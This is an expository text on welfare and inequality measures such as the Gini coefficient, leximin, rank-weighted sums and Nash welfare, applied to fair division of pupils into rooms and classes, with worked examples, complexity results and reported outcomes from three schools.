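| **Utilitarian welfare** | better | equal |
| **Maximin** | equal | better or equal |
| **Leximin** | better | better |
| **Gini welfare** | better | better |
| **Gini coefficient** | worse | better |

Leximin and Gini welfare always rank the dominating profile higher. Utilitarian welfare and maximin never rank it lower, but they may rank the two profiles equally. Trannoy and Weymark note that a welfare function agrees with the dominance ranking if it is increasing, treats everyone alike, and is quasiconcave, meaning that a blend of two profiles is never worse than the worse of the two.

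For Gini welfare, one can check this directly. Substituting the formula for G in terms of the cumulative totals gives

μ(1 − G) = (2(C₁ + … + Cₙ₋₁) + Cₙ)/n²,

where μ is average utility. Every Cₖ has a positive weight, so raising any of them without lowering another raises Gini welfare.

The Gini coefficient fails because of the gain at the top. The change from Grouping 1 to Grouping 2 can be split into two steps. First, one person rises from 3 to 19, which makes (3, 3, 3, 19) and raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.429. That person then gives 1, 2 and 6 to the other three, which lowers it to 0.196. The transfers undo only part of the increase, so Grouping 2 scores worse even though each person has more than in Grouping 1.

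### When leximin accepts more inequality

Leximin places no limit on gains at the top, although people often describe it as the most egalitarian ranking. It ranks (4, 5, 9, 1000) above (4, 5, 9, 10), even though the first has a Gini coefficient of 0.735 and the second 0.196. It can also favour a more unequal distribution that leaves people in the middle worse off. *Comparing Degrees of Inequality Aversion* (Bosmans, 2005) compares two distributions of income among three people.

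| Distribution | Total | Share of the poorest | Share of the poorest two | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (19, 57, 76) | 152 | 12.5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| (20, 20, 130) | 170 | 11.8% | 23.5% | 0.43 |

The Lorenz curve of (19, 57, 76) is higher at both points than that of (20, 20, 130), so it is more equal by every measure that agrees with Lorenz dominance. Leximin nevertheless ranks (20, 20, 130) higher because its poorest person has 1 more. Its middle income is 37 lower and its highest is 54 higher, but neither difference affects the ranking.

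Leximin can thus rank a less equal grouping higher because its total is larger, but the limit depends on the worst-off person's share. That person's utility is the total multiplied by their share of it. If the total grows by a factor r, leximin ranks the new grouping higher as long as the worst-off person's share stays above 1/r of its old value. In Bosmans's example, the total grows by a factor of 1.118 and the poorest person's share falls from 12.5% to 11.8%, which is still above the limit of about 11.2%.

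In absolute terms, the same limit is that the worst-off person may fall further behind the average as long as the average rises by more than the gap grows. Here the average rises by 6, from 50.7 to 56.7, and the gap grows by 5, from 31.7 to 36.7. If the worst-off person's utility doesn't change, leximin compares the second worst-off person's utility, and so on up the list. When the total is fixed, leximin accepts no fall in the worst-off person's share.

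The example also casts doubt on the usual scale of inequality aversion. Economists often rank distributions by the sum of u^(1−ε)/(1−ε) over incomes u. (At ε = 1, log u replaces the formula.) Setting ε to 0 gives the plain sum of incomes, and the ranking approaches leximin as ε grows, so economists usually interpret a higher ε as stronger aversion to inequality. Bosmans finds, however, that the sum favours (19, 57, 76) for ε between about 0.4 and 14.5, and the more unequal (20, 20, 130) for any higher ε. The interpretation can fail when both distributions are unequal, though it works when one of them is perfectly equal.

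One might look for a ranking that always favours the more equal of two profiles, except when that profile is worse for some and better for nobody. Bosmans proves that no ranking can do this if it also counts every Pareto improvement as better and treats people alike. Adding an invented profile to the room example shows why:

- Grouping 1, with (3, 3, 3, 3), is more equal than (2.8, 5.2, 5.2, 5.2), and its worst-off person has more. The ranking must therefore put Grouping 1 above the invented profile.
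- The invented profile has a higher Lorenz curve than Grouping 2, with (4, 5, 9, 10), and its second-lowest utility is higher, at 5.2 against 5. The ranking must put it above Grouping 2.
- Everyone is better off in Grouping 2 than in Grouping 1, so Grouping 2 must rank above Grouping 1.

These demands form a cycle, so any ranking that counts gains must violate one of the first two. Leximin violates the demand to rank the invented profile above Grouping 2, because the lowest utility is 2.8 in the invented profile and 4 in Grouping 2. Other rankings violate a different demand, and they sometimes rank the more equal distribution higher when leximin does not. Bosmans shows that this happens for some pairs of distributions under every continuous ranking that counts all gains and agrees with Lorenz dominance when totals are equal, even one that is almost indistinguishable from the plain sum.

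## Rank-weighted welfare, from the simple sum to leximin

Leximin never levels down, but it can give up most of the total welfare for a small gain for the worst-off. Waxman and colleagues show this with n people in a ring, where n is a multiple of k. Each person values the next k people at 1 and everyone else at 0, and the people have to form exactly k groups.

Grouping every kth person together puts everyone with one friend. With k = 3, the groups are persons 1, 4, 7 and so on; persons 2, 5, 8 and so on; and persons 3, 6, 9 and so on. Each person is with the friend k places ahead but none of the nearer friends, so everyone has a utility of 1 and the total is n.

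Every other grouping leaves somebody without a friend in their group. If everyone in a group has a friend there, we can keep moving from a member to one of their friends in the group until we have gone all the way round the ring. Each step covers at most k places, so the group needs at least n/k members. Since there are k groups, each must have exactly n/k members, and every step must cover exactly k places.

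Alternatively, one can cut the ring into k blocks of neighbours. Only the last k people in each block then lose any of their k friends, so the total is nk − k²(k + 1)/2. For large n, this is close to nk, which no grouping can exceed. The table shows the result for k = 3 and 300 people.

| Grouping | No friends | 1 friend | 2 friends | 3 friends | Total | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every third person** | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
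| **Blocks of neighbours** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 291 | 882 | 0.02 |

Leximin ranks the first grouping higher, although 294 people have 585 fewer friends between them than in the blocks and only three people have more, by one friend each. The Gini coefficient also favours the first grouping, but it is so low for the blocks that a school looking only at that number would hardly suspect that three people had no friends.

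Waxman and colleagues describe the possible loss of total utility as unbounded. In this example, the best total is at most k times the leximin total, because nobody can have more than k friends and leximin gives everybody one. But k has no upper limit, so no single limit on the loss covers all cases. The blocks have 2.94 times the leximin total in the table, and 9.9 times with k = 10 and 10,000 people. If pupils list three friends each and some division gives everyone at least one, the leximin division has at least a third of the highest possible total.

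### Gini welfare

Gini welfare, the average utility multiplied by 1 − G, is less extreme. It is 2.88 for the blocks and 1 for the other grouping, so it ranks the blocks higher.

Like the sum, it is a weighted total of utilities, but its weights depend on rank. Let S be the sum of the gaps. The average is T/n and G is S/(nT), so Gini welfare equals T/n − S/n². Substituting the rank formula for S, Σ (2i − n − 1) u₍ᵢ₎, gives

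Gini welfare = Σ (2(n − i) + 1) u₍ᵢ₎ / n².

For four people, the weights from the worst-off to the best-off are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

| Grouping | Calculation | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7×3 + 5×3 + 3×3 + 1×3)/16 | 3 |
| 2 | (7×4 + 5×5 + 3×9 + 1×10)/16 | 5.625 |
| 3 | (7×2 + 5×10 + 3×10 + 1×10)/16 | 6.5 |

The order is 3, 2, 1, as for the sum. Every weight is positive, so a Pareto improvement always raises Gini welfare. The weights add up to 1, so adding 10 to everybody's utility adds 10 to every score. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on where the scale starts, and utilities can be negative.

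*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* interprets Gini welfare, which it calls the Sen mean, as the average of the lower of two utilities when two people are picked at random and the same person can be picked twice. In Grouping 3, the lower utility is 2 if A is picked at least once, which happens in 7 of the 16 possible pairs of picks, and 10 otherwise.

Lesca and Perny, in *LP Solvable Models for Multiagent Fair Allocation Problems*, illustrate the need for such a measure with three reviewers who divide conference papers among themselves. The assignment with the highest total gives them utilities of 14, 11 and 7. Another gives them 10, 11 and 10, for a total of 31 instead of 32. Gini welfare is 9.1 for the first and 10.1 for the second, so the second ranks higher despite its slightly lower total.

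Gini welfare also settles a conflict between intuitions that Wei (2025) describes in *Measure of Morality*. One might prefer (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because both are unequal and (5, 9) has the larger total. These preferences form a cycle. Gini welfare is 6 for both (6, 6) and (5, 9) and 6.25 for (6, 7), which reverses the last preference and makes the first a tie.

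Stark (2025), in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*, objects that Gini welfare rises even when only the best-off person gains. The simplest version of Stark's alternative is (1 − α)T − αS/n, where α is the weight on the gaps. It gives the same ranking as Gini welfare when α = ½. With four people, a gain of 1 for the best-off person raises T by 1 and S/n by ¾, so the score falls if α is above 4/7.

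But this brings back levelling down. At α = 0.8, Grouping 1 scores 2.4, Grouping 3 scores 1.6 and Grouping 2 scores 1.2, although everyone is better off in Grouping 2 than in Grouping 1. No value of α ranks Grouping 2 first, because as α rises, the top-ranked grouping changes directly from Grouping 3 to Grouping 1.

### Moving weight towards the bottom

To favour Grouping 2, one has to give more weight to the lowest utility. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, studied the general form

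W(u) = Σ wᵢ u₍ᵢ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0.

W increases with every Pareto improvement if every weight is positive, and it satisfies the transfer principle if each weight is larger than the next. Equal weights give the same ranking as the sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin. Leximin is the limit as each weight becomes overwhelmingly larger than the next.

Choosing a separate weight for each of 300 ranks would be hopeless. Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, offer a family with a single parameter, δ. Its weights are

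wᵢ = ((n − i + 1)^δ − (n − i)^δ) / n^δ.

If δ is a whole number, it is the number of random picks in the interpretation above. The expected result is the average with one pick and Gini welfare with two. As the number of picks grows, they are more likely to include the worst-off person.

| δ | Weights, from the worst-off up | Grouping 1 | Grouping 2 | Grouping 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
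| 2 | 0.438, 0.313, 0.188, 0.063 | 3 | 5.63 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.578, 0.297, 0.109, 0.016 | 3 | 4.94 | 5.38 |
| 4 | 0.684, 0.254, 0.059, 0.004 | 3 | 4.57 | 4.53 |
| 8 | 0.900, 0.096, 0.004, 0.00002 | 3 | 4.12 | 2.80 |

Grouping 3 still leads at δ = 3, but Grouping 2 leads at δ = 4. From δ = 8 on, the order is 2, 1, 3, the same as leximin's.

The rarer the worst-off are, the larger δ must be to protect them. In the ring of 300 people, only 1% have no friends when the groups are blocks of neighbours, so a few random picks will probably miss them. The blocks score higher up to δ = 60, and the grouping that gives everyone one friend scores higher from δ = 61. In a ring of 3,000, the blocks still leave only three people friendless, and the change comes at a δ of about 600. A value of δ that protects one person in a group of four therefore does very little for one pupil in a large school.

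*Measuring economic inequality and risk* (2015) gives the inequality index matching each member of this family as a weighted area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve. The weight at p, the fraction of people counted from the bottom, is proportional to (1 − p)^(δ−2). The weight is constant at δ = 2, which gives the ordinary Gini coefficient, and higher values of δ put more weight on the gap near the bottom.

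When a school has to choose one division, as it normally does, weighted sums of this kind can't select every reasonable compromise, even if all the weights can be chosen freely. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) studies recommender systems, where both users and recommended items have utilities. It proves that such sums can select every outcome that no other outcome dominates in terms of generalised Lorenz curves, but the proof relies on randomising between rankings, which makes intermediate outcomes possible.

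Suppose three groupings give two people utilities of (5, 5), (3, 10) and (1, 19). None dominates another. A rank-weighted sum ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5) only if the weight on the lower utility is less than 2.5 times the weight on the higher one, and above (1, 19) only if it is more than 4.5 times as large. No weights satisfy both conditions, so a rank-weighted sum can never select (3, 10). Maximizing the product of the utilities does select it, because its product is 30, compared with 25 for (5, 5) and 19 for (1, 19).

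### Sums that ignore rank

Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms. This is the ε = 1 case of the additive family from the discussion of inequality aversion, and that family also runs from the plain sum to leximin. In the room example, Grouping 3 ranks first until ε reaches about 1.15, and Grouping 2 ranks first after that. The full order matches leximin's once ε exceeds about 4.4.

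The two families weigh gains against losses differently. In Grouping 2, A has 4 and B has 9. Under Gini welfare, a small gain for A makes up for a loss to B up to 7/3 times as large, because their weights are 7/16 and 3/16. The same would hold if B had 5.5 or 9.9. Chen and Hooker (2020) point out in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that the ratio in the additive family is (u_B/u_A)^ε. This is 2.25 at ε = 1 and about 5 at ε = 2, and it would fall if B's utility were closer to A's.

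Choosing ε is no easier than choosing δ. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) estimated ε for individuals and found that it varied widely. The average was 0.67 with one estimation method and 0.43 with another, and the estimates formed two clusters with both. An average ε may therefore represent few people's views.

Newbery (1970) proved in *A theorem on the measurement of inequality* that no additive function can reproduce the Gini ranking, even among distributions with the same average. To show why, we can start with the two ways of assigning tutors that gave three students utilities of (2, 2, 8) and (1, 5, 6), and add a fourth student whose utility is the same under both.

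| Fourth student's utility | Sum of gaps with (2, 2, 8) | Sum of gaps with (1, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 34 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |

If the fourth student has 12, the Gini coefficient ranks (1, 5, 6) above (2, 2, 8). If the fourth student has 2, it ranks the two equally. No sum of f(uᵢ) can give both rankings. The fourth student's term is the same on both sides and cancels out, so f(1) + f(5) + f(6) would have to be both larger than f(2) + f(2) + f(8) and equal to it.

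The conclusion changes if people's welfare may depend on how they compare with others. *Social welfare and the Gini coefficient revisited* (1985) extends Newbery's negative result but also obtains positive ones by including a person's rank or deprivation in that person's utility. For example, each person's new utility could be their original utility minus 1/n times the sum of their gaps to everyone better off. In Grouping 3, A then has 2 − 24/4 = −4, and the others still have 10. The average is 6.5, which equals the Gini welfare. But if the roommates' ratings already reflect such comparisons, this counts them twice.

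### What a compromise has to give up

The fourth student illustrates separability, which requires that people with the same utility in two groupings make no difference to how those groupings are ranked. Additive functions and leximin have this property, but Gini welfare does not. Separability lets a school that wants to move two pupils ignore everyone the move doesn't affect. But someone who cares about how pupils stand relative to one another may think the unaffected pupils matter too.

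Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that separability, combined with four other conditions, leaves only two kinds of ranking, leximin and weak utilitarianism. Weak utilitarianism always ranks a larger sum of utilities higher but may break ties between equal sums by another rule. As Sakamoto reports, the other conditions are strong Pareto, anonymity, a minimal equity condition that rules out leximax, and the assumption that the ranking stays the same if everybody's utility u becomes a + bu, with the same a and the same positive b for all.

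Both kinds of compromise therefore have to break one of these conditions. Rank-weighted sums keep the freedom to change the scale but give up separability. The additive family is separable, but its ranking of groupings can change when the scale does. For example, at ε = 1, Grouping 3 has a higher product of utilities than Grouping 2, 2,000 to 1,800, but if everybody's utility were 1 lower, Grouping 2 would win by 864 to 729.

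*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) considers a third family, named after Kolm, alongside power means and Gini functions. Each family ranges from total utility to the utility of the worst-off person. In its unweighted form, Kolm's ranking uses the sum of −e^(−κu) over everyone, where a higher κ gives more weight to the worse-off. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change this ranking, but changing the unit can. At κ = 0.1 it puts Grouping 3 first, but if every utility were multiplied by three, it would put Grouping 2 first. The score that reproduces leximin for whole-number utilities, Σ (n + 1)^(−uᵢ), belongs to this family, with κ = ln(n + 1) and the sign reversed.

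Sakamoto regards separability as the least legitimate of the axioms and replaces it with rank-separability, which ignores only ranks that have the same utility in both profiles. Combined with strong Pareto, anonymity and the transfer principle, rank-separability allows a broader class of rules, which Sakamoto calls generalised leximin. Such a rule divides the ranks into blocks from the bottom up, calculates a weighted sum for each block, and compares the lowest block first. The rule is a rank-weighted sum if there is only one block and leximin if every rank has its own block.

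Other rules fall in between. Suppose the two lowest ranks form the first block, with weights 3 and 1. Grouping 2 then scores 3×4 + 5 = 17 and Grouping 3 scores 3×2 + 10 = 16, so Grouping 2 wins without considering the two best-off people. With weights 2 and 1, Grouping 3 would win by 14 to 13.

### Is leximin the most inequality-averse ranking?

Both families approach leximin as they give more priority to the worse-off. Bosmans shows that whether leximin is the most inequality-averse ranking possible depends on the test used to decide which of two distributions is more equal. One ranking is at least as inequality-averse as another if it always favours the distribution that is more equal by that test at least as strongly as the other ranking does.

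The least demanding test of equality says only that perfect equality is more equal than any unequal distribution. On this test, the most inequality-averse rankings that respect Pareto improvements are exactly those that always favour the distribution with the higher minimum. If everybody has e in one distribution, and the other is unequal but not a Pareto improvement on it, then somebody in the other has less than e, so its minimum is lower. Conversely, suppose a ranking favours the equal distribution in all such cases, and u has a higher minimum than v. For any e between the two minimums, the ranking must put u above the distribution that gives everyone e, and that distribution above v, so it ranks u above v.

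Leximin is one of these rankings, but so is the rule that compares the minimum first and the average second. Lesca and Perny note that this rule ranks (10, 10, 10, 40) and (10, 20, 20, 20) equally, because both have the same minimum and the same total. The rule would even prefer the first profile if its best-off person had 41, which makes it hard to call the rule extremely averse to inequality. Leximin is the only one of these rankings that satisfies separability.

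A somewhat stricter test, which compares the ratios between people at neighbouring ranks, selects the same rankings. But under Lorenz dominance, the test Bosmans considers ideal, no ranking that respects Pareto improvements is the most inequality-averse, as the earlier cycle of three profiles implies. The test also cannot order the additive family by inequality aversion, because for any two values of ε, only the higher value favours the more equal distribution in some cases, and only the lower value does in others. Leximin's extreme priority for the worst-off is therefore not the same as extreme inequality aversion.

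### Nash welfare

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of all utilities, the nth root of their product, so it ranks groupings the same way as the additive family does at ε = 1. Pagano and Schlenga were the first to study it for additively separable hedonic games. Grouping 1 has a Nash welfare of 3, Grouping 2 has 6.51 and Grouping 3 has 6.69.

The main attraction of Nash welfare is that multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number never changes the ranking. When A reported values ten times as large, the ranking of Groupings 2 and 3 changed under both the sum and the minimum. The products become 18,000 and 20,000, so Grouping 3 stays ahead. However, Chen and Hooker see a difficulty in the usual justification for Nash welfare, which assumes that utilities are not comparable between people. This assumption arguably excludes the comparisons needed to judge fairness.

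The sum depends only on how much two people value each other in total, while Nash welfare also depends on how that total is split between them. In an example from Pagano and Schlenga, there are two pairs, and in each pair one person values the other at 4 and is valued at 0 in return. The utilities are 4, 0, 4 and 0, so the sum is 8 and Nash welfare is 0. If everyone valued their partner at 2, the sum would still be 8, but Nash welfare would be 2.

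A single utility of 0 makes the whole product 0. Pagano and Schlenga count this as an advantage because being alone gives a utility of 0, so Nash welfare avoids leaving anyone alone. But it also prevents Nash welfare from being a compromise in the ring example. The blocks leave three people friendless and score 0, so the grouping with one friend each ranks higher with a score of 1, with the same loss in total utility as under leximin. If the three friendless people had a utility of just 0.01, the blocks would rank higher, with a score of 2.79. If one pupil has no friends in any possible division, all divisions tie at 0.

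The method cannot be used with negative utilities, because two negative numbers have a positive product. Pagano and Schlenga therefore consider only groupings in which nobody would be better off alone.

### Thresholds in units of utility

Chen and Hooker complain that parameters such as ε have no clear meaning outside the formula. They prefer a threshold Δ in the same units as utility. People within Δ of the worst-off count as disadvantaged and deserve priority. Their starting point is a function by Hooker and Williams:

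F₁(u) = (n − 1)Δ + n u₍₁₎ + Σ max(0, uᵢ − u₍₁₎ − Δ).

Apart from the constant at the front, the function counts anyone within Δ of the worst-off as if they had the lowest utility, and anyone above that range at their own utility minus Δ. At Δ = 0 the function is the plain sum, and for a large enough Δ it ranks by the minimum. In the room example, Grouping 3 leads Grouping 2 by 32 to 31 at Δ = 4, the two tie at Δ = 5, and Grouping 2 leads by 34 to 32 at Δ = 6.

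F₁ does not account for how disadvantaged people other than the worst-off are doing, so Chen and Hooker use it only to determine the lowest utility. They then hold that utility fixed and use a second function to determine the second lowest, and so on. Once the next person's utility is more than Δ above the lowest, they choose the remaining utilities to maximize the total. This combines the sum with leximin, which they call leximax, rather than with maximin.

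These functions can violate the transfer principle. With Δ = 3, F₁ is 8 for (0, 2, 5). If the best-off person gives 1 to the middle one, the profile becomes (0, 3, 4) and F₁ falls to 7, because the donor's loss lowers F₁ but the recipient's gain doesn't raise it. Chen and Hooker defend a weaker requirement that covers only transfers from everyone at or above some rank to everyone at or below a lower one, where the donors all give the same amount and the recipients all receive the same amount. A small transfer of this kind never lowers the value of their functions.

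Chen and Hooker's *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (2021) also describes a function that works the other way round. It adds up utilities but does not count anything a person has beyond Δ above the lowest utility. It satisfies the transfer principle in the sense that no transfer lowers the score, but it violates strong Pareto because some gains to better-off people do not raise it.

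The two functions treat the ring of 300 people in opposite ways. The table leaves out the constant in F₁, which is the same for both groupings.

| Function | Δ | Every third person | Blocks of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F₁** | 1 | 300 | 585 |
| **F₁** | 2 | 300 | 291 |
| **Capped sum** | 1 | 300 | 297 |
| **Capped sum** | 2 | 300 | 591 |

Under F₁, a threshold of one friend favours the blocks and a threshold of two favours giving everybody one friend, while the capped sum reverses these results. Unlike δ, Δ doesn't need adjusting for a larger ring, since the same values still favour the same groupings with 3,000 people. But even if a school agrees to treat a difference of two friends as the limit, whether three pupils are left friendless still depends on which of the two rules it uses.

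## Finding fair groupings, and what happened in three schools

All of these rules compare groupings that somebody has already listed. Listing every grouping is easy for the four roommates, who can pair up in only three ways. But 20 people can pair up in about 655 million ways, and a school can split 50 pupils into two classes of 25 in about 63 trillion ways. Nobody can check them all, so finding the fairest grouping requires a shortcut.

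For pairs, we can find the highest possible minimum by testing different targets. For each target t, we keep only the pairs in which both people would have at least t, and check whether everyone can be placed using these pairs. This is a matching problem, for which fast algorithms exist. In the room example, a target of 4 leaves the pairs AC, BC and BD, and everyone has a roommate if we choose AC and BD. With a target of 5, A has no possible roommate, so the highest minimum is 4.

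A similar method finds the leximin grouping. When utilities are whole numbers, the score Σ (n + 1)^(−uᵢ) adds one term for each person, so each pair contributes a fixed amount regardless of who shares the other rooms. The leximin grouping is the set of pairs with the lowest total, which can be found by solving the weighted version of the matching problem. This method doesn't work for the Gini coefficient, because the gap between two people in different rooms depends on who shares each room.

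### Why larger groups are harder

The problem changes when groups have three members. Suppose all friendships are mutual and each friend counts 1. A grouping into threes gives everyone a utility of 2 exactly when each group consists of three mutual friends. Deciding whether such a grouping exists is the partition into triangles problem, which is NP-hard.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of people. No such method exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. Particular year groups may still be easy to divide, and the running time need not grow exponentially.

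Aziz and colleagues prove that finding the highest minimum in additively separable hedonic games is NP-hard even when people may form any number of groups. They start from the problem of dividing jobs among identical machines so that the least busy machine has as much work as possible. We can think of the machines as team captains and the jobs as players. Each captain values a player at the length of the job, and each player values every captain at P, the combined length of all jobs. Captains value each other at −(P + 1), so any two captains on the same team would both have negative utility. The best grouping therefore gives each captain a separate team, and its lowest utility equals the workload of the least busy machine. A fast method for finding the highest minimum would therefore also solve the scheduling problem quickly, but that problem is NP-hard even when the job lengths are small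 numbers.

A variation on this construction shows that minimising the Gini coefficient is NP-hard too. Suppose two captains and five players must form exactly two teams. Both captains value the players at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, which adds up to 12, and each player values either captain at 6. All other values are 0. If the captains lead different teams, every player has 6, and the captains have 12 between them. The minimum is then 6 and the Gini coefficient 0 if the captains split the 12 evenly, and both are worse otherwise. If the captains join the same team, the players in the other team have 0. (Should the captains form a team of their own, everyone has 0 and the coefficient is undefined.)

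Players rated 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 can be split into two teams with equal totals, 3 + 3 and 2 + 2 + 2. The obvious method, giving the best remaining player to whichever captain has the lower total so far, produces totals of 7 and 5 instead. For a long list of large numbers, deciding whether an even split exists is NP-hard.

Even a school that happened to find the fairest division might be unable to confirm it. Elkind and colleagues credit Aziz, Brandt and Seedig with showing that checking whether a grouping has the highest possible minimum is also intractable.

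### One friend or two

In the simplest model of school classes, pupils place no negative values on each other, but the number and size of classes are limited. Waxman and colleagues show that requiring classes of equal size does not make the problem easier. Suppose a fast method could decide whether equal classes can give everyone at least δ friends. It could be applied to 50 pupils and two classes of any size by adding 50 invented pupils who list all the real ones as friends, and asking for two classes of 50. The real pupils do not list the invented ones, so their utilities don't change. The invented pupils can fill each class up to 50, and they always have enough friends there. The method would therefore also solve the problem without the size requirement, which is NP-hard if δ is 2 or more.

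If δ is 1 and the two classes can be any size, the problem is easy. It only requires finding a ring of friends for each class, in which each pupil lists the next. Pupils outside the rings can then join the class of someone on their list. Any who are left over list only one another, so they can stay together.

Waxman and colleagues extend this method to any fixed number of classes with fixed minimum sizes. However, part of the method tries all sets of pupils up to almost twice the minimum size. This is manageable for a minimum of three but not for a minimum of 25, so the method is of little use to a school that wants five full classes.

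### Guarantees short of the best

If the best grouping is too hard to compute, one can look for a fast method whose result is always within some factor of the best. Elkind and colleagues study this problem for the highest minimum in their two friends-and-enemies models, with no limits on the number or size of groups.

When an enemy counts −n, everyone can have a positive score only if each group consists of at least two people who are all friends with one another. A known fast algorithm finds such a grouping, with two or three people in each group, whenever one exists. Everyone then scores at least 1, and since nobody can score more than n − 1, the lowest score is within a factor of n − 1 of the best possible.

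For 100 people, this guarantees a minimum of 1 when the best possible minimum might be close to 99. Yet Elkind and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can do much better. For any ε above 0, none can guarantee a factor that grows like n^(1−ε).

When an enemy counts only −1/n, finding the best minimum is still NP-hard, but the guarantees are better. The algorithm puts people in the same group whenever a chain of friendships connects them, so everyone keeps all their friends. If everyone has at least two friends, its minimum is within a factor of 2 − 6/(n + 3) of the best possible, or 1.8 for 27 people. In the worst case, somebody with two friends shares a group with n − 3 enemies and has 2 − (n − 3)/n = 1 + 3/n, while the best possible minimum is at most 2.

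Someone with only one friend may end up with 1 − (n − 2)/n = 2/n when the best minimum is nearly 1. The approximation factor then rises to n/2, or 13.5 for 27 people. If all friendships are mutual, another algorithm guarantees a factor of 2 − 4/(n + 2).

These results are less useful for schools than they sound. Putting all 27 people in one group achieves the same factor of 1.8, because the calculation already assumes that everyone shares a group with all their enemies. A factor also requires a meaningful zero point, which leximin does not need, and the factor covers only the worst-off person.

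### Drawing lots between groupings

Another way to make the problem easier is to allow a lottery. Suppose three friends have a double room and a single, and each gets a utility of 6 from sharing with either of the others. Whoever takes the single room gets 0, so every grouping has the profile (0, 6, 6). If they draw lots with equal chances, each has an expected utility of 4.

Hartman and colleagues apply leximin to expected utilities and prove that finding the best lottery is no harder than maximising weighted sums, if utilities are not negative. Their method needs a solver that can find the grouping with the highest Σ cᵢuᵢ for any non-negative weights cᵢ. Each weight belongs to a particular person, rather than to a rank as in Gini welfare.

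We can use weighted sums to find the best minimum. If the weights add up to 1, the lowest expected utility under any lottery is at most the weighted average of all expected utilities. That average is at most the highest weighted sum of any single grouping. In the example, with weights of ⅓, every grouping has a weighted sum of 4, so no lottery can give everyone more than 4. The equal lottery gives everyone 4, so its minimum is the best possible.

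Some choice of weights always makes the limit exact. One can therefore find the best minimum by trying different weights and running the solver to find the best grouping for each. The full method has n steps. Step t maximises the combined expected utility of the t worst-off people without lowering the totals from earlier steps. If the solver guarantees only a fraction of the best weighted sum, such as 90%, the lottery is leximin-optimal to within the same fraction.

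This result applies to additively separable hedonic games with non-negative utilities. Giving a person a weight of 2 is the same as doubling every value that person assigns, so a method that maximises the ordinary sum can also maximise a weighted one. Weighted matching algorithms do this quickly when the groups are pairs. Maximising the sum is NP-hard for classes of roughly equal size, but there are programs that work well in practice.

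The lottery is fair only before the draw. The three friends' expected utilities have a Gini coefficient of 0, but any grouping they draw has a Gini coefficient of 0.333 and leaves one of them sleeping alone. The friends could even this out by taking turns in the single room, but pupils usually stay in the same class all year.

### Friendship lists from three schools

Waxman and colleagues looked for single divisions of real pupils using search methods that are not guaranteed to find the best one. They had friendship lists from three schools:

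- In School 1, 127 pupils listed three friends each, and every friend counted 1.
- In School 2, 146 pupils ranked up to five friends, with values from 5 down to 1.
- In School 3, 109 pupils ranked five friends in the same way, and the task was to form five classes.

KaHIP, a program for dividing networks, was the benchmark for total utility. It searches for classes of roughly equal size that keep as much friendship as possible within them, regardless of how that friendship is distributed among the pupils.

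The second method, simulated annealing, repeatedly moves a random pupil to another class or swaps two pupils. It keeps every change that improves the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it get past divisions that no single move or swap would improve. The score is n × δ − n_δ, where n is the number of pupils, δ is the lowest utility and n_δ is the number of pupils who have it. The exact utilities of the other pupils do not affect the score. With 127 pupils, a division that leaves one pupil friendless scores −1, and a division where ten pupils have one friend and the others have more scores 117.

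The third method, a hill climb, compares whole profiles by leximin. It picks two classes at random and moves the pupil whose move most improves the leximin ranking. After several rounds without improvement, it starts again from another division. It keeps the best division it found.

Waxman and colleagues started both the annealing and the hill climb from random divisions and from KaHIP's divisions. For School 3, they report only the runs that started from KaHIP's divisions.

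| School | Method | Lowest | Average | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | KaHIP | 0 | 2.52 | 0.113 |
| | Annealing, random start | 1 | 1.65 | 0.133 |
| | Annealing, KaHIP start | 1 | 2.38 | 0.095 |
| | Leximin climb, random start | 1 | 1.85 | 0.105 |
| | Leximin climb, KaHIP start | 1 | 2.51 | 0.096 |
| **2** | KaHIP | 0 | 11.50 | 0.084 |
| | Annealing, random start | 2 | 5.0 | 0.101 |
| | Annealing, KaHIP start | 4 | 10.67 | 0.089 |
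| | Leximin climb, random start | 1 | 7.26 | 0.100 |
| | Leximin climb, KaHIP start | 4 | 11.27 | 0.076 |
| **3** | KaHIP | 4 | 12.09 | 0.070 |
| | Annealing, KaHIP start | 6 | 11.74 | 0.074 |
| | Leximin climb, KaHIP start | 6 | 12.01 | 0.067 |

In School 1, KaHIP kept 320 of the 381 listed friendships within classes but left at least one pupil without any. The leximin climb from KaHIP's division kept 319 and gave every pupil at least one friend. In the ring example, by contrast, guaranteeing everyone a friend reduced the total by about two-thirds.

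Raising the lowest utility also reduced the total only slightly in the other two schools. In School 2, the lowest utility rose from 0 to 4 while the average fell by about 2%. In School 3, the lowest rose from 4 to 6 while the total fell from 1,318 to 1,310. Because the favourite friend counts for 5 points, a pupil with 4 points may have only one listed friend in the class, but a pupil with 6 must have at least two.

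The starting point strongly affected the results. From a random start, annealing in School 1 gave everyone a friend but kept only 210 friendships. The search can get stuck in practice, much as it does with maximin. The climb takes all pupils into account, but it stops when no single move helps, even if several moves together would lead to a better division. In School 2, starting from KaHIP's division raised the average and also the minimum, which went from 2 to 4 for annealing and from 1 to 4 for the climb.

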